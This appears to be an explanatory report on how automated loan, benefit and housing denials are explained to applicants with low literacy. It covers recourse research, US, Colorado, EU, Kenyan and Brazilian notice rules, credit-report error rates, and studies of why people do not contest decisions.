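# Explaining AI denials so that people with low literacy can act on them

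## Automated denials and the people who struggle to use their explanations

Lenders, benefit agencies and housing authorities use automated systems to decide who gets a loan, a payment or a home. A denial is a decision that refuses, cuts or worsens something a person applied for or already had; US law calls it an adverse action. People learn of it through a denial notice (in US credit law, an adverse action notice), which often comes with some explanation. Since about 2017 researchers have tried to make that explanation useful, mainly by computing what the applicant could change to get a different decision. Most of their experiments with people used online volunteers who read well. Their research far less often includes applicants who struggle to read, who hear the explanation over the phone or who depend on someone else to pass it on.

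Amina, an invented applicant, asks for $200 from a phone lender, a company that makes small loans through mobile phones. The lender's system denies her request. Her file shows regular mobile-money deposits (payments into an account she runs from a phone) in each of the last six months, one loan marked as repaid late two months ago, and $500 owed elsewhere. She can read only a little and shares a phone. Whether an explanation can help her depends first on how the system reached its decision.

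### Scores, rules and where the explanation comes from

Many systems work by a score. The system turns each fact about the applicant into a number, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With facts x₁ to x_d and weights w₁ to w_d, the simplest version is

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

and the system approves when the score is zero or more. The constant w₀ does the work of the threshold, since a stricter lender simply sets it lower. In a sum like this one fact can make up for another. Six months of steady deposits might outweigh a late repayment, and whether they do in Amina's case depends on the lender's scoring rule. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, analysed models of this form and pointed out that the threshold alone can settle whether a person has any way through. An applicant may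 be able to reach a lenient cut-off by changes within her power and have no means of reaching a strict one.

Other systems apply fixed rules, under which a strength in one area usually cannot make up for a problem in another. US public housing, for example, bars families with net assets above $100,000 and, with some exceptions, families that own a home they could live in. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) turned a simplified version of these rules into a program and ran it on every possible combination of circumstances. Of 2,304 combinations, 2,292 led to denial, and 2,204 of those denials had two or more separate reasons. These figures count combinations rather than families, so they do not give the share of real applicants with multiple reasons for denial, but they show how easily reasons accumulate when each rule can lead to denial by itself.

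Neither design produces a sentence that an applicant could use. A score is a number, and a rule engine at best records which rules matched. Something else has to write the explanation, and how closely it is tied to the decision matters a good deal. Ustun and colleagues work directly from the model that makes the decision. Their program searches for changes that would turn the refusal into an approval, and can prove when none exist. At the other extreme, a separate program writes the explanation afterwards. Arunkumar studied language models in this role, giving them the rules, the application and the decision and asking them to explain the outcome. In some tests the models did not receive the rules, as happens when a company uses a language model to explain the decisions of a system that the model cannot inspect.

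One of Arunkumar's test cases is a family with assets above the limit who also own a suitable home. A small language model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

### Kinds of explanation

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes two questions that a denied loan applicant has: why did this happen, and what can I do to get the loan in future? The usual kinds of explanation differ in how fully they answer the second question.

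A reason list gives the few factors that counted most against the applicant, but not how much they must change. Lenders also use the terms "reason codes" and "principal reasons". Amina's list might read "late repayment; debts with other lenders".

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. A range is a counterfactual explanation that gives a span of acceptable values instead of a single target, such as any income from £45,000 to £55,000.

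Recourse is a change that a person can actually make and that would reverse the decision if they reapplied. Ustun and colleagues give a hypothetical applicant who could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, or by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. Many counterfactual explanations offer little or no recourse, such as "Had you been ten years older" or one that requires income to rise from $50,000 to $1 million. Sometimes no recourse exists. Arunkumar examined denials with more than one reason, holding fixed the facts that an applicant could not reasonably be asked to change. No route to approval remained in 45% of these denials under the food-assistance rules, 70% under the student-aid rules and 86% under the public-housing rules. These percentages again count combinations, not people.

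The remaining option is to contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong or unfair by correcting data, appealing or asking for a human review. If Amina did repay her loan on time, she can ask the lender to correct the mark in her file. Contesting and recourse call for different explanations. Someone who wants to contest needs to know which record the system used, and a target for next time is of little use to her.

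The last term in this group is recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, without changing the request, would reverse the denial. The explanation about the family's assets lacks recourse validity, but one that cited both the assets and the home would have it. This is a minimum standard, because an explanation can meet it without indicating what that change is. Amina might succeed if she asked for $50 instead of $200, but that would be a different request, so it would not count towards recourse validity.

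### How many people have low literacy

Low literacy means difficulty reading and using ordinary written text. The best measure of it in richer countries is the Survey of Adult Skills, a test of people aged 16 to 65 run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the latest round, from 2023, 26% of adults on average scored at or below Level 1 in literacy (17% at Level 1 and 9% below it), according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile.

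Adults at Level 1 can find a piece of information on a single page of up to a few hundred words, if the question closely matches the text and little else on the page distracts them. Most adults below Level 1 can judge whether a sentence makes sense and pick a word or number out of a very short text. The survey did not test denial notices, but it seems reasonable to infer that two pages mixing reasons with legal wording would be too hard for many people in both groups, while "You owe $500 to another lender" would not.

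The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* examined a task in which people judged whether sentences made sense. Most adults with low skills got most of the items right, but slowly. Readers at Level 1 took about six seconds per item, compared with about four for the best readers, and those just below Level 1 took the longest. A long notice is therefore tiring even for someone who can understand each of its sentences. Migrants make up 38% of the group that the OECD calls struggling readers. Some of them read well in another language and may need a translation more than a simpler text.

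Worldwide figures use a much lower standard. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, counts as literate anyone who can read and write, with understanding, a short simple sentence about everyday life. By that standard, 88% of people aged 15 and over were literate in 2024, and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a notice from the UN's economic and social department, puts the number who were not literate at 739 million adults and young people, two-thirds of them women. Some countries test people's literacy and others only ask them about it, as Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2* explains for UNESCO's statistics institute, and only a little over half of countries supplied any adult figures for 2015 to 2024.

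Our World in Data (2026), a research site that republishes the UNESCO series, warns that the literacy rate does not show whether people can use reading in daily life, for example to fill out a job application. This is why rich countries can report near-universal literacy while a quarter of their adults score at or below Level 1. Amina might well count as literate in the UNESCO figures and still be unable to act on a written notice.

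### Difficulties that studies confuse with low literacy

Weak number skills often go with weak reading, but not always. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults are at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. Within that group, 64% are weak in both, 20% in literacy only and 16% in numeracy only. The 84% with weak reading are about 26% of all adults, the figure given above.

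Weak reading and weak number skills can make an explanation hard to use in different ways. Someone who reads well but struggles with numbers may understand "reduce your debt from $3,250 to $1,000" but be unable to work out how much to pay. Someone who struggles only with reading may easily do the subtraction once somebody reads the sentence aloud.

Having little digital experience is different from having low literacy, since someone who can barely read can still send voice messages all day. The UN measures digital skills by asking whether people have recently done certain things online. Among internet users in the countries that report, 84% have at least basic skills in communication but only 57% in safety. AI literacy, under the definition adopted in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), is the ability to evaluate, interact with and use AI systems. Even a law professor may have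 very little of it. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) notes that researchers now distinguish AI literacy from digital, scientific and media literacy.

Surveys that measure both digital and AI literacy do not always use both measures in their analysis. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey that asked how familiar people were with terms such as "phishing" and "cache" and, on a second scale, how well they understood terms such as "neural networks". The analysis used only the digital scale. That choice is defensible, but it means the results are not evidence about AI knowledge, let alone reading.

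Even studies about low literacy can mix different measures of it. In *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, about loan apps and similar software. Their definition of low literacy refers to a level on a UNESCO test, but they recruited people who said they had difficulty with text-heavy phone screens. Twelve of the 34 had nine or more years of schooling, and for many the obstacle was that the screens were in English. Pervez and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the group as having limited proficiency in English-dominant systems. The study is among the closest to Amina's situation because it concerns people who borrow by phone and get relatives to help with the screen, but it is weaker evidence about people who cannot read a simple notice in their own language.

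### From message to result

An applicant can successfully act on an explanation when five things happen in turn: the message arrives, she understands it, it points to a step that is feasible for her, she takes the step, and the step works. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so losses multiply. If, hypothetically, 80% of the applicants who reach each stage get past it, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) complete all five. Better wording helps applicants understand the explanation and may help them take the step, but it doesn't help if the explanation points to the wrong change.

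Amina could drop out at any step. Because she shares a phone, someone else may see a text message first. That person might delete it, or might read it to her and so become a helper. A helper is anyone who reads, explains or acts for the applicant, such as a relative, an agent, a caseworker or a lawyer. Researchers use the term intermediary. The lender might instead use a phone menu (interactive voice response), an automated call that plays recordings and takes key presses or speech. Amina would then not have to read the message, but someone else could still answer the call.

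People can receive an explanation without understanding it. In the Lahore study, 85% of participants did not understand basic app permissions, which Android users see routinely. Asking "did you understand?" is a poor check because it is easy to say yes. Teach-back is a stricter check, in which people say in their own words what they heard and what they will do next. The other steps between receiving an explanation and acting on it are harder to measure.

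Suppose Amina does understand that she was denied because of her late repayment and her debts. She cannot undo the late repayment. She could pay down the debts, but they total $500, and someone who needs to borrow $200 is unlikely to have that much spare. Even a perfectly clear message may therefore fail at the third link, because it leaves her with no feasible step to take. If a feasible step does exist, she still has to find the money and time for it and then apply again.

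The step may also fail because Amina's natural reading of the explanation is wrong. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses the example of an applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, refused because the balance is too low. This applicant will probably assume that if a certain higher balance is enough, a still higher one is enough too, and that a small rise in income in the meantime can do no harm. She would be right if the model were a simple sum with positive weights on both, but she may be wrong if it is more complex, because a higher income or balance may not always help. All such advice also assumes that the lender's system stays the same, and Karimi and colleagues note that recommendations commonly take for granted that what would have worked before the denial will work now. If the lender changes its weights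 while Amina is paying off her debt, she may follow the explanation exactly and still be refused.

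## What a denial notice must say and how readers fare with it

If Amina lived in the United States, her lender would have to explain the denial in writing, but it would not have to tell her how to get a different answer. Federal law has required lenders to give reasons since 1976. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require something similar of landlords, employers, insurers and others who use automated systems. These laws specify in some detail what a notice must contain and when a company must send it, but they are looser about whether the recipient can read it.

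### US credit: reasons without targets

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were denied. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons for a denial must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

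A lender may leave out the reasons and tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. This gives applicants who struggle to read another point where they may give up, since they have to find that statement in the notice, send a request and then read a second letter.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explains the notice requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor such as the age of her car has to do with credit. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period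 of residence".

A lawful list for Amina could therefore read "repayment record; debts with other lenders". People used to such letters unconsciously infer what was wrong with each item. Someone who has never dealt with a credit score might reasonably wonder whether the lender wanted her to have fewer debts or more experience of borrowing.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. In an example with invented numbers, Amina's lender uses a scorecard with a pass mark of 70, and she scores 57.

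| Factor | Amina's points | Average of those who just passed | Amina's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Amina's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 30 | 22 | none | 24 | none |
| Repayment record | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Debts elsewhere | 10 | 17 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| Time as a customer | 12 | 12 | none | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 57 | 71 | | 72 | |

Compared with people who just passed, Amina's biggest problem is the late repayment. Compared with all applicants, it is her debts, and her time as a customer is listed as a third reason. Both lists are lawful, but neither would show that she is 13 points short. Suppose an applicant with no other debts earns 22 points on that factor. If Amina paid off the $500, her score would rise to 69 and the lender would refuse her again. The law requires the reasons to be accurate, as "debts with other lenders" is, but it does not require them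 to be useful as advice.

Fixed rules lead to plainer notices because when one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. When a lender scores an application and then has an employee review it, the reasons must come from the stage that the application failed. If the score was borderline and the employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

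### The second list, and the rest of the letter

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a company relies on a report from a credit bureau or a similar agency. It covers landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. A company that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. It must also name the agency that supplied the report and tell the person that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. Amina needs this information if the late mark in her file is wrong.

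The CFPB points out that the factors that lowered a credit score do not count as the reasons for the lender's decision. One letter may therefore contain two lists. The distinction makes sense, because a credit bureau may have lowered someone's score for many recent inquiries while the lender refused her over her income. But it is probably hard for readers at Level 1, who are easily distracted by other text on a page. A combined notice may give them nine items in two lists that look alike, only one of which explains the denial.

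Regulation B also requires a paragraph about discrimination, in words substantially similar to an official model. The model opens with a sentence of about 70 words. Lenders may write their notices in other languages if they provide an English version on request, but the regulation does not require translation.

If Amina applies by phone and the lender turns her down, it must still ask for her name and address so that it can notify her in writing. If she declines to give them, the lender has no further duty to notify her. Legally, the lender has notified her once it delivers or mails a notice to her last known address, even if someone else opens it.

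### AI models and the checklist

Many lenders base these notices on the sample forms in Regulation B. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an online copy of the appendix, lists ten of them. Four notify applicants of a denial, and another tells them that they may ask for the reasons. The denial forms include a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. The checklist is built around income, debts and references, so it fits poorly with a model that also uses data on where people shop.

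The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers the case of a lender whose algorithm is so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify why it refused someone. The bureau's position was that such a lender must still give specific reasons.

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender that uses AI may not tick the nearest box on the checklist if that box does not give the real reason. It has to change the form, or tick "other" and explain. In the bureau's example, a model rejects an applicant because of her profession. Telling her that her projected income was insufficient would probably break the law, even if the lender thought that profession predicted future income. Similarly, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops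 would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

Giving the true reason is honest, and it also helps the applicant act. If a lender marked Amina down for her occupation but wrote "income insufficient", she might spend months trying to earn more in the same job. The true reason would also be easier to understand, because "you work as a street trader" is more concrete than "income insufficient".

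The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, and it argued that nobody should have relied heavily on guidance that was generally non-binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing the documents.

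Most of what the circulars said still holds, because they interpreted rules that the bureau did not repeal. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and the official commentary still requires them to match the factors that the lender scored. The warning against ticking the closest box also comes from existing rules, since the 2023 circular quoted it from the appendix to Regulation B. But lenders and applicants have lost the bureau's account of how those rules apply to particular AI models, such as the one that scores professions, though a court could reach the same conclusion without it.

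The larger change is probably in enforcement. The bureau announced that it would not prioritise pursuing companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance during the review. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still enforce consumer credit law, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves. An applicant who cannot understand her notice is less able to recognise whether it is unlawful, so she depends more than most on someone else checking it.

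### Colorado's plain-language duty

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers automated decisions about lending, and also about education, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a system's output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI law. A briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), noted at the time that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law's start on 1 January 2027. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date and noted that California's own rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

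A company covered by the Colorado law must describe an adverse decision, and the automated system's part in it, in plain language within 30 days of the decision. It must offer a simple process for requesting more information, including the kinds and sources of personal data used. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and how to ask for a human review, which the company has to offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Its notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. The law does not mention low literacy, so a native English speaker who can barely read has to rely on the plain-language requirement, and the law does not define "plain language".

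The legislature left the details to the state's Department of Law, which published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them in October. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a trade news report of 2 December, reported that the department had adopted them. The adopted rules cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as new loans, and set out when a company may refuse a human review.

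The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went much further than the statute on how a notice should look and read, though its wording may differ from what the department finally adopted. It required companies to:

- use plain, straightforward language without technical or legal jargon, taking into account the "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the person receiving the notice;
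- write in the languages they ordinarily use with customers, and in the language they have used with that particular customer;
- make notices readable on small screens, and print mailed ones in at least 12-point type;
- follow recognised accessibility standards online, and elsewhere tell people with disabilities how to get another format;
- send the notice by two routes, such as e-mail and post, if they have two ways of reaching the person.

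Among these US rules, the clause about vulnerabilities comes closest to a duty towards people who read little. A lender that knows it serves many such customers would find it hard to argue that a dense page takes their characteristics into account. But the rule set no reading level and did not require companies to test notices on anyone. It also required the notice itself to be in writing. Companies could use a toll-free number to give further information and instructions, but a person who needed to hear the explanation would first have had to find the number in the text.

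A lender that deals with everyone in English would have met the August draft's language rule with an English notice, although the statute's separate duty towards people with limited English would still apply. According to the American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' group, the draft replaced a mandated list of languages with whatever languages a business ordinarily uses, a change the association welcomed.

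### Reasons, scores and missing papers

The August draft also required specific reasons, which the statute does not explicitly mention. As under Regulation B, a company could not just cite internal policies, and it had to disclose any fact that led to automatic denial. If the reason was a score, the company had to give the score and the data behind it. In one example, a tenant had to pay a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100. Giving the score and its data is more open than only mentioning that there was a score, but a reader with weak number skills may take 82 out of 100 for a good mark.

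The most practical requirement applied when a company refused someone because her file was incomplete. The company had to tell her so and list what it still needed, such as five years of employment history. That list is close to an instruction that a person can follow. But the company did not have to accept the missing papers until the person asked for a human review, so someone who understood the list and posted the documents without asking for a review might have had them ignored.

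Business groups opposed several of these provisions. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) responded to the October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Crenshaw objected to disclosing scores because applicants might use them to work out how a model operates. He also objected to the requirement to name every source of personal data, including individual data brokers, schools and employers. People who want to contest a decision need those names, because they cannot correct a record without knowing who holds it. But a lender that buys data through several suppliers may not know where each item originated, and Crenshaw argued that tracing it could be impossible at scale.

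He also asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover simple cut-offs, such as an income limit, because they involve no discretion. The August draft had treated as covered a system that refused help with closing costs to home buyers earning over $75,000. If simple cut-offs were excluded, people denied by one would lose their right to a notice under this law, although their denials are the easiest kind to explain accurately in one short sentence.

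Amina's case would also differ from a tenant's. A lender that already sends a federal notice need not send a separate Colorado one if the federal notice also meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, this meant adding how to request more information, correct data and seek a human review. The letter would be longer, but the federal list of reasons would not change, and "length of residence" would still be an acceptable reason.

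Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, so applicants cannot sue under it. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The department is therefore unlikely to start with notices that are merely too hard to read.

### How hard the model wordings are to read

The August draft contained sample wordings for several sectors, which companies could treat as a guide to what "plain" means. One can estimate their difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

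grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sample for a denied home insurance claim has 48 words, 3 sentences and 85 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 1.77 − 15.59, or about 11.5, the level of a student near the end of high school. The sample for a child rejected by a private high school has 69 words, 3 sentences and 126 syllables, which gives a grade of about 15, the level of a university student.

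Individual sentences can be much easier or harder to read than these averages. "Insurer A has denied your claim" scores at about grade 4. The sentence that gives the reasons has 25 words, including "inferences", "likelihood" and "geographic location", and scores at about grade 16. A weak reader may therefore learn that the insurer denied the claim but not why. The insurance sample also opens with 17 words about the automated system, so a slow reader must first work through something she can do nothing about.

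The formula is crude. It does not measure whether a short word is unfamiliar or whether a reader knows what to do next, and one long word changes the score of a passage this short considerably. But the gap between grade 11 and what adults at or below Level 1 can manage is too large for these faults to explain. The samples also cover only the decision, the role of the system and the reasons, and a real notice would need paragraphs about rights and requests as well.

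### Europe, Kenya and Brazil

In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to ask how an automated decision about them was made. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough.

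The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and goes beyond the reason list that satisfies US credit law, but the court left companies free to use other forms. EU law also lets a company give the information orally if the person asks for that and has proved who she is, which suits someone who cannot read the letter. But she has to know about the right and ask for the explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the role of certain high-risk systems in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

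Kenya, where phone lending is common, has a rule closer to Amina's circumstances. Under its Data Protection Act of 2019, a company that makes a significant decision about someone purely by automated means must tell her so in writing. She can then ask the company to reconsider, or to take a new decision that is not purely automated. The notice does not have to list reasons. Brazil's data protection law of 2018 lets people ask for a review of automated decisions that affect their interests, including credit decisions. On request, the company must give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, though it may withhold trade secrets.

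In Kenya, Amina would have a right to written notice that her refusal was automated, and in Brazil she would have a right to an explanation of the criteria if she asked for one. The right to a review may be easier for her to use, because it takes one request, which a relative could help her make, and she would not have to understand the scoring first.

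## Deciding which action to offer

A review is only one of the things Amina might ask for, so whoever writes her explanation has to decide which action to offer her. It makes sense to check four options in order. If the data about her are wrong, she should get them corrected. If the data are right but the decision is mistaken or unfair, she should appeal. If the decision is sound but she can change the facts behind it, she should change them and reapply. If none of this would help, the writer should tell her so and name somewhere else to try.

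### Why correction comes first

Advice about what to change depends on the applicant's file being correct. ProPublica (2026) interviewed Kwami Abdul-Bey, who could not refinance his home or car. Each lender told him that he did not have enough years of credit. By his account, he had paid a mortgage for a decade, but it had vanished from his credit history and the credit bureaus refused to restore it. The lenders' reason matched his file, but a program that searched for changes he could make would have recommended spending years building a history he already had.

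Correcting an error can also cost an applicant far less than changing her circumstances. Amina scores 57 on her lender's scorecard, where the pass mark is 70, and paying off her debts would bring her only to 69. Suppose a clean repayment record earns 20 points, and she has 5 because of a late mark. If the late mark is an error, correcting it raises her score to 72 and she gets the loan. A lender that looked first at what she could change might tell her to find $500 that she doesn't need.

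The option to appeal comes before advice to change the applicant's circumstances because she shouldn't have to spend money to make up for a lender's mistake. The deadline to appeal can also pass while she saves. Telling her that nothing will help has to come last, since incorrect information in her file or a misapplied rule can make a case look hopeless when it isn't.

The lender can do most of this checking before it sends anything. It can compare the application with the file, rerun its rules and search for changes that would work. But it may have no way of knowing whether Amina paid late, so it has to ask her a specific question, such as "Our record shows that you paid back $60 on 9 October, five days late. Is that right?" She can answer that from memory or from a payment message on her phone, but she can't do much with the phrase "repayment record".

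If the lender made the mark itself, one call could settle the matter. If the mark came from another company through a credit bureau, she would probably need at least two. In the US, fixing an error generally means contacting both the bureau and the company that supplied the information, according to the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*

### How often files are wrong and disputes succeed

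The best figures come from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. It asked a nationally representative sample of people with credit histories to check their reports from the three national bureaus and dispute any errors that might matter, then compared their reports and scores before and after. One in four people found an error that might affect their score, and four in five of those who filed disputes got some change to a report. Of all participants, 20% had a report changed, 13% had their score change, and 5% had a score change large enough that it might affect whether they got credit or on what terms.

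Most disputes therefore changed the file without making much difference to the person's prospects. The FTC later reported that 52 of the 262 people who disputed something moved into a better risk band. A lender can spare applicants some disappointment by rerunning the decision with the disputed item corrected. If Amina would then pass, the lender should tell her so in the explanation. If she would still fail, it should tell her that the correction won't get her this loan but may help her elsewhere.

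The study is old, and the FTC encouraged its participants to use the dispute process, so people on their own may well do worse. Nothing as good seems to have replaced it, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still relied on it for error rates this June (NCLC, 2026). A more recent survey by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) found errors in 44% of the reports that volunteers managed to check. According to its *Credit Checkup*, more than a quarter of those who checked found serious errors involving debts, and a significant number of participants had difficulty getting their free reports online. The survey's error rates are probably too high for the general population, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer.

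Denied applicants probably have more errors in their files than other people, because a harmful error can cause a denial. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a harmful error in their file. If a lender denies 60% of those 50 and 30% of everyone else, it denies 30 people with an error and 285 without one. About 10% of denials then involve an error, compared with 5% of applications. Asking one question about the record takes so little effort that it seems worthwhile even if nine in ten people reply that the record is right.

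Getting an error fixed may have become harder. Americans who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain through the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes the outcome. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of these complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. The rate at Equifax, which had just agreed to reform its dispute process under a CFPB order, did not fall similarly.

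The timing matches the cuts at the CFPB. The bureaus blame illegitimate complaints, many of them from firms that charge people to challenge negative entries. The CFPB also found that companies defined "closed with non-monetary relief" differently, which makes the bureaus hard to compare. These points may explain part of the decline, but a surge in illegitimate complaints would presumably have reached Equifax too. The figures also leave out disputes that people file directly with the bureaus, and the results of those disputes are not public.

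Even a successful dispute can take too long for someone who needs $200 now. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers complaints from people who reported that they had already contacted the credit bureau. In the latest months it covers, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond, and some of their replies nearly copied text they had used over 1,000 times. TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million items in 2021, or roughly 220,000 items each, though it says it has since added staff.

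Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant interviewed by ProPublica, tried four times to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her credit report. The last time, she enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. If this can happen to an accountant, it could easily happen to someone with low literacy who has a relative write the letter.

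India's figures look better on speed. TransUnion CIBIL, a large Indian credit bureau, received about 2.29 million complaints in the 2024–25 financial year, three-quarters of them about problems on the lenders' side. Only about 2% were not resolved by the deadline. However, the figures count complaints rather than confirmed errors, and they don't include how many led to a correction. In notes on the previous year's complaints, TransUnion CIBIL said that most of those about its own work concerned records of past credit applications, which some people may have forgotten making.

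### Spotting errors in the data and in the logic

Asking applicants to check a record works only if they can recognise a mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this in an online experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a panel of paid volunteers, and showed each person five invented credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as true, and accepted or challenged each decision, earning money for correct answers.

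Two of the decisions were correct: an approval and a denial. The other three were wrongful denials:

- a data error, in which the system counted a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile;
- reliance on a single factor, in which the system looked only at debt collections and disregarded, among other things, an income of £180,000;
- a missing factor, in which the system never considered an income of £280,000.

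Belton and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation, all laid out as tables. One listed all the data available to the system, used or not, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. Another listed only the factors that the system used, with how much each mattered and whether it helped or hurt. A third gave both kinds of information, but only for the factors used. The last added the exact decision rule to the third. The table gives the approximate share of participants who judged each wrongful denial correctly, and the average over all five decisions.

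| Explanation | Data error | Single factor | Missing factor | All five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Factors used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| Combination plus rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

Nearly everyone caught the data error, whichever explanation they saw. Errors of logic were much harder to spot, and people who learned more about the logic did worse. Guessing would have given 50%, so the 31% in the bottom row means that most people who saw the rule were persuaded that a bad decision was right. Of those who saw all the data, 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% in the other groups. The other groups were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

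Belton and colleagues suggest that when people are told a rule, they check whether the system followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not design the experiment to test it. The experiment also had no group without an explanation. The researchers judged errors of logic against a simplified model's predictions of missed payments, so a real lender might defend the denials they counted as errors.

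This evidence doesn't come from people with low literacy. The participants could read a table with several columns and had the true profile in front of them, whereas Amina would have to compare the record with her memory. Still, checking one fact about her own life is much simpler than judging a scoring rule, so she could probably do it if someone read the fact aloud. The lender or an independent reviewer should check the scoring rule, because even confident readers often miss a bad one.

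### Why people do not contest

Many people who believe they are right still give up. The FTC went back to 121 participants from its 2012 study whose disputes remained unresolved. Eighty-four still thought some of the information was wrong, and half of them planned to drop the matter. About a quarter of those giving up lacked the time, and a tenth had little hope of success.

Others never start. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 people on low and middle incomes in India, mainly in Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used instant-loan apps. All had lost income during the pandemic. Banks had often been out of reach, local moneylenders had harassed some of them, and asking relatives for money was humiliating, so an app that paid out within minutes felt like a favour. Several were delighted to take part because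 they hoped the researchers would pass on their thanks to the loan companies.

People who feel grateful to a lender are unlikely to accuse it of a mistake. Participants saw sharing their contacts and location as a test of honesty, and accepted fees that took 20–25% of some loans. One called the app a friend that ignored caste, religion and skin colour, and said he could not find fault with it. Even people who suspected the system was biased tended to work around it. One woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she guessed men got higher limits.

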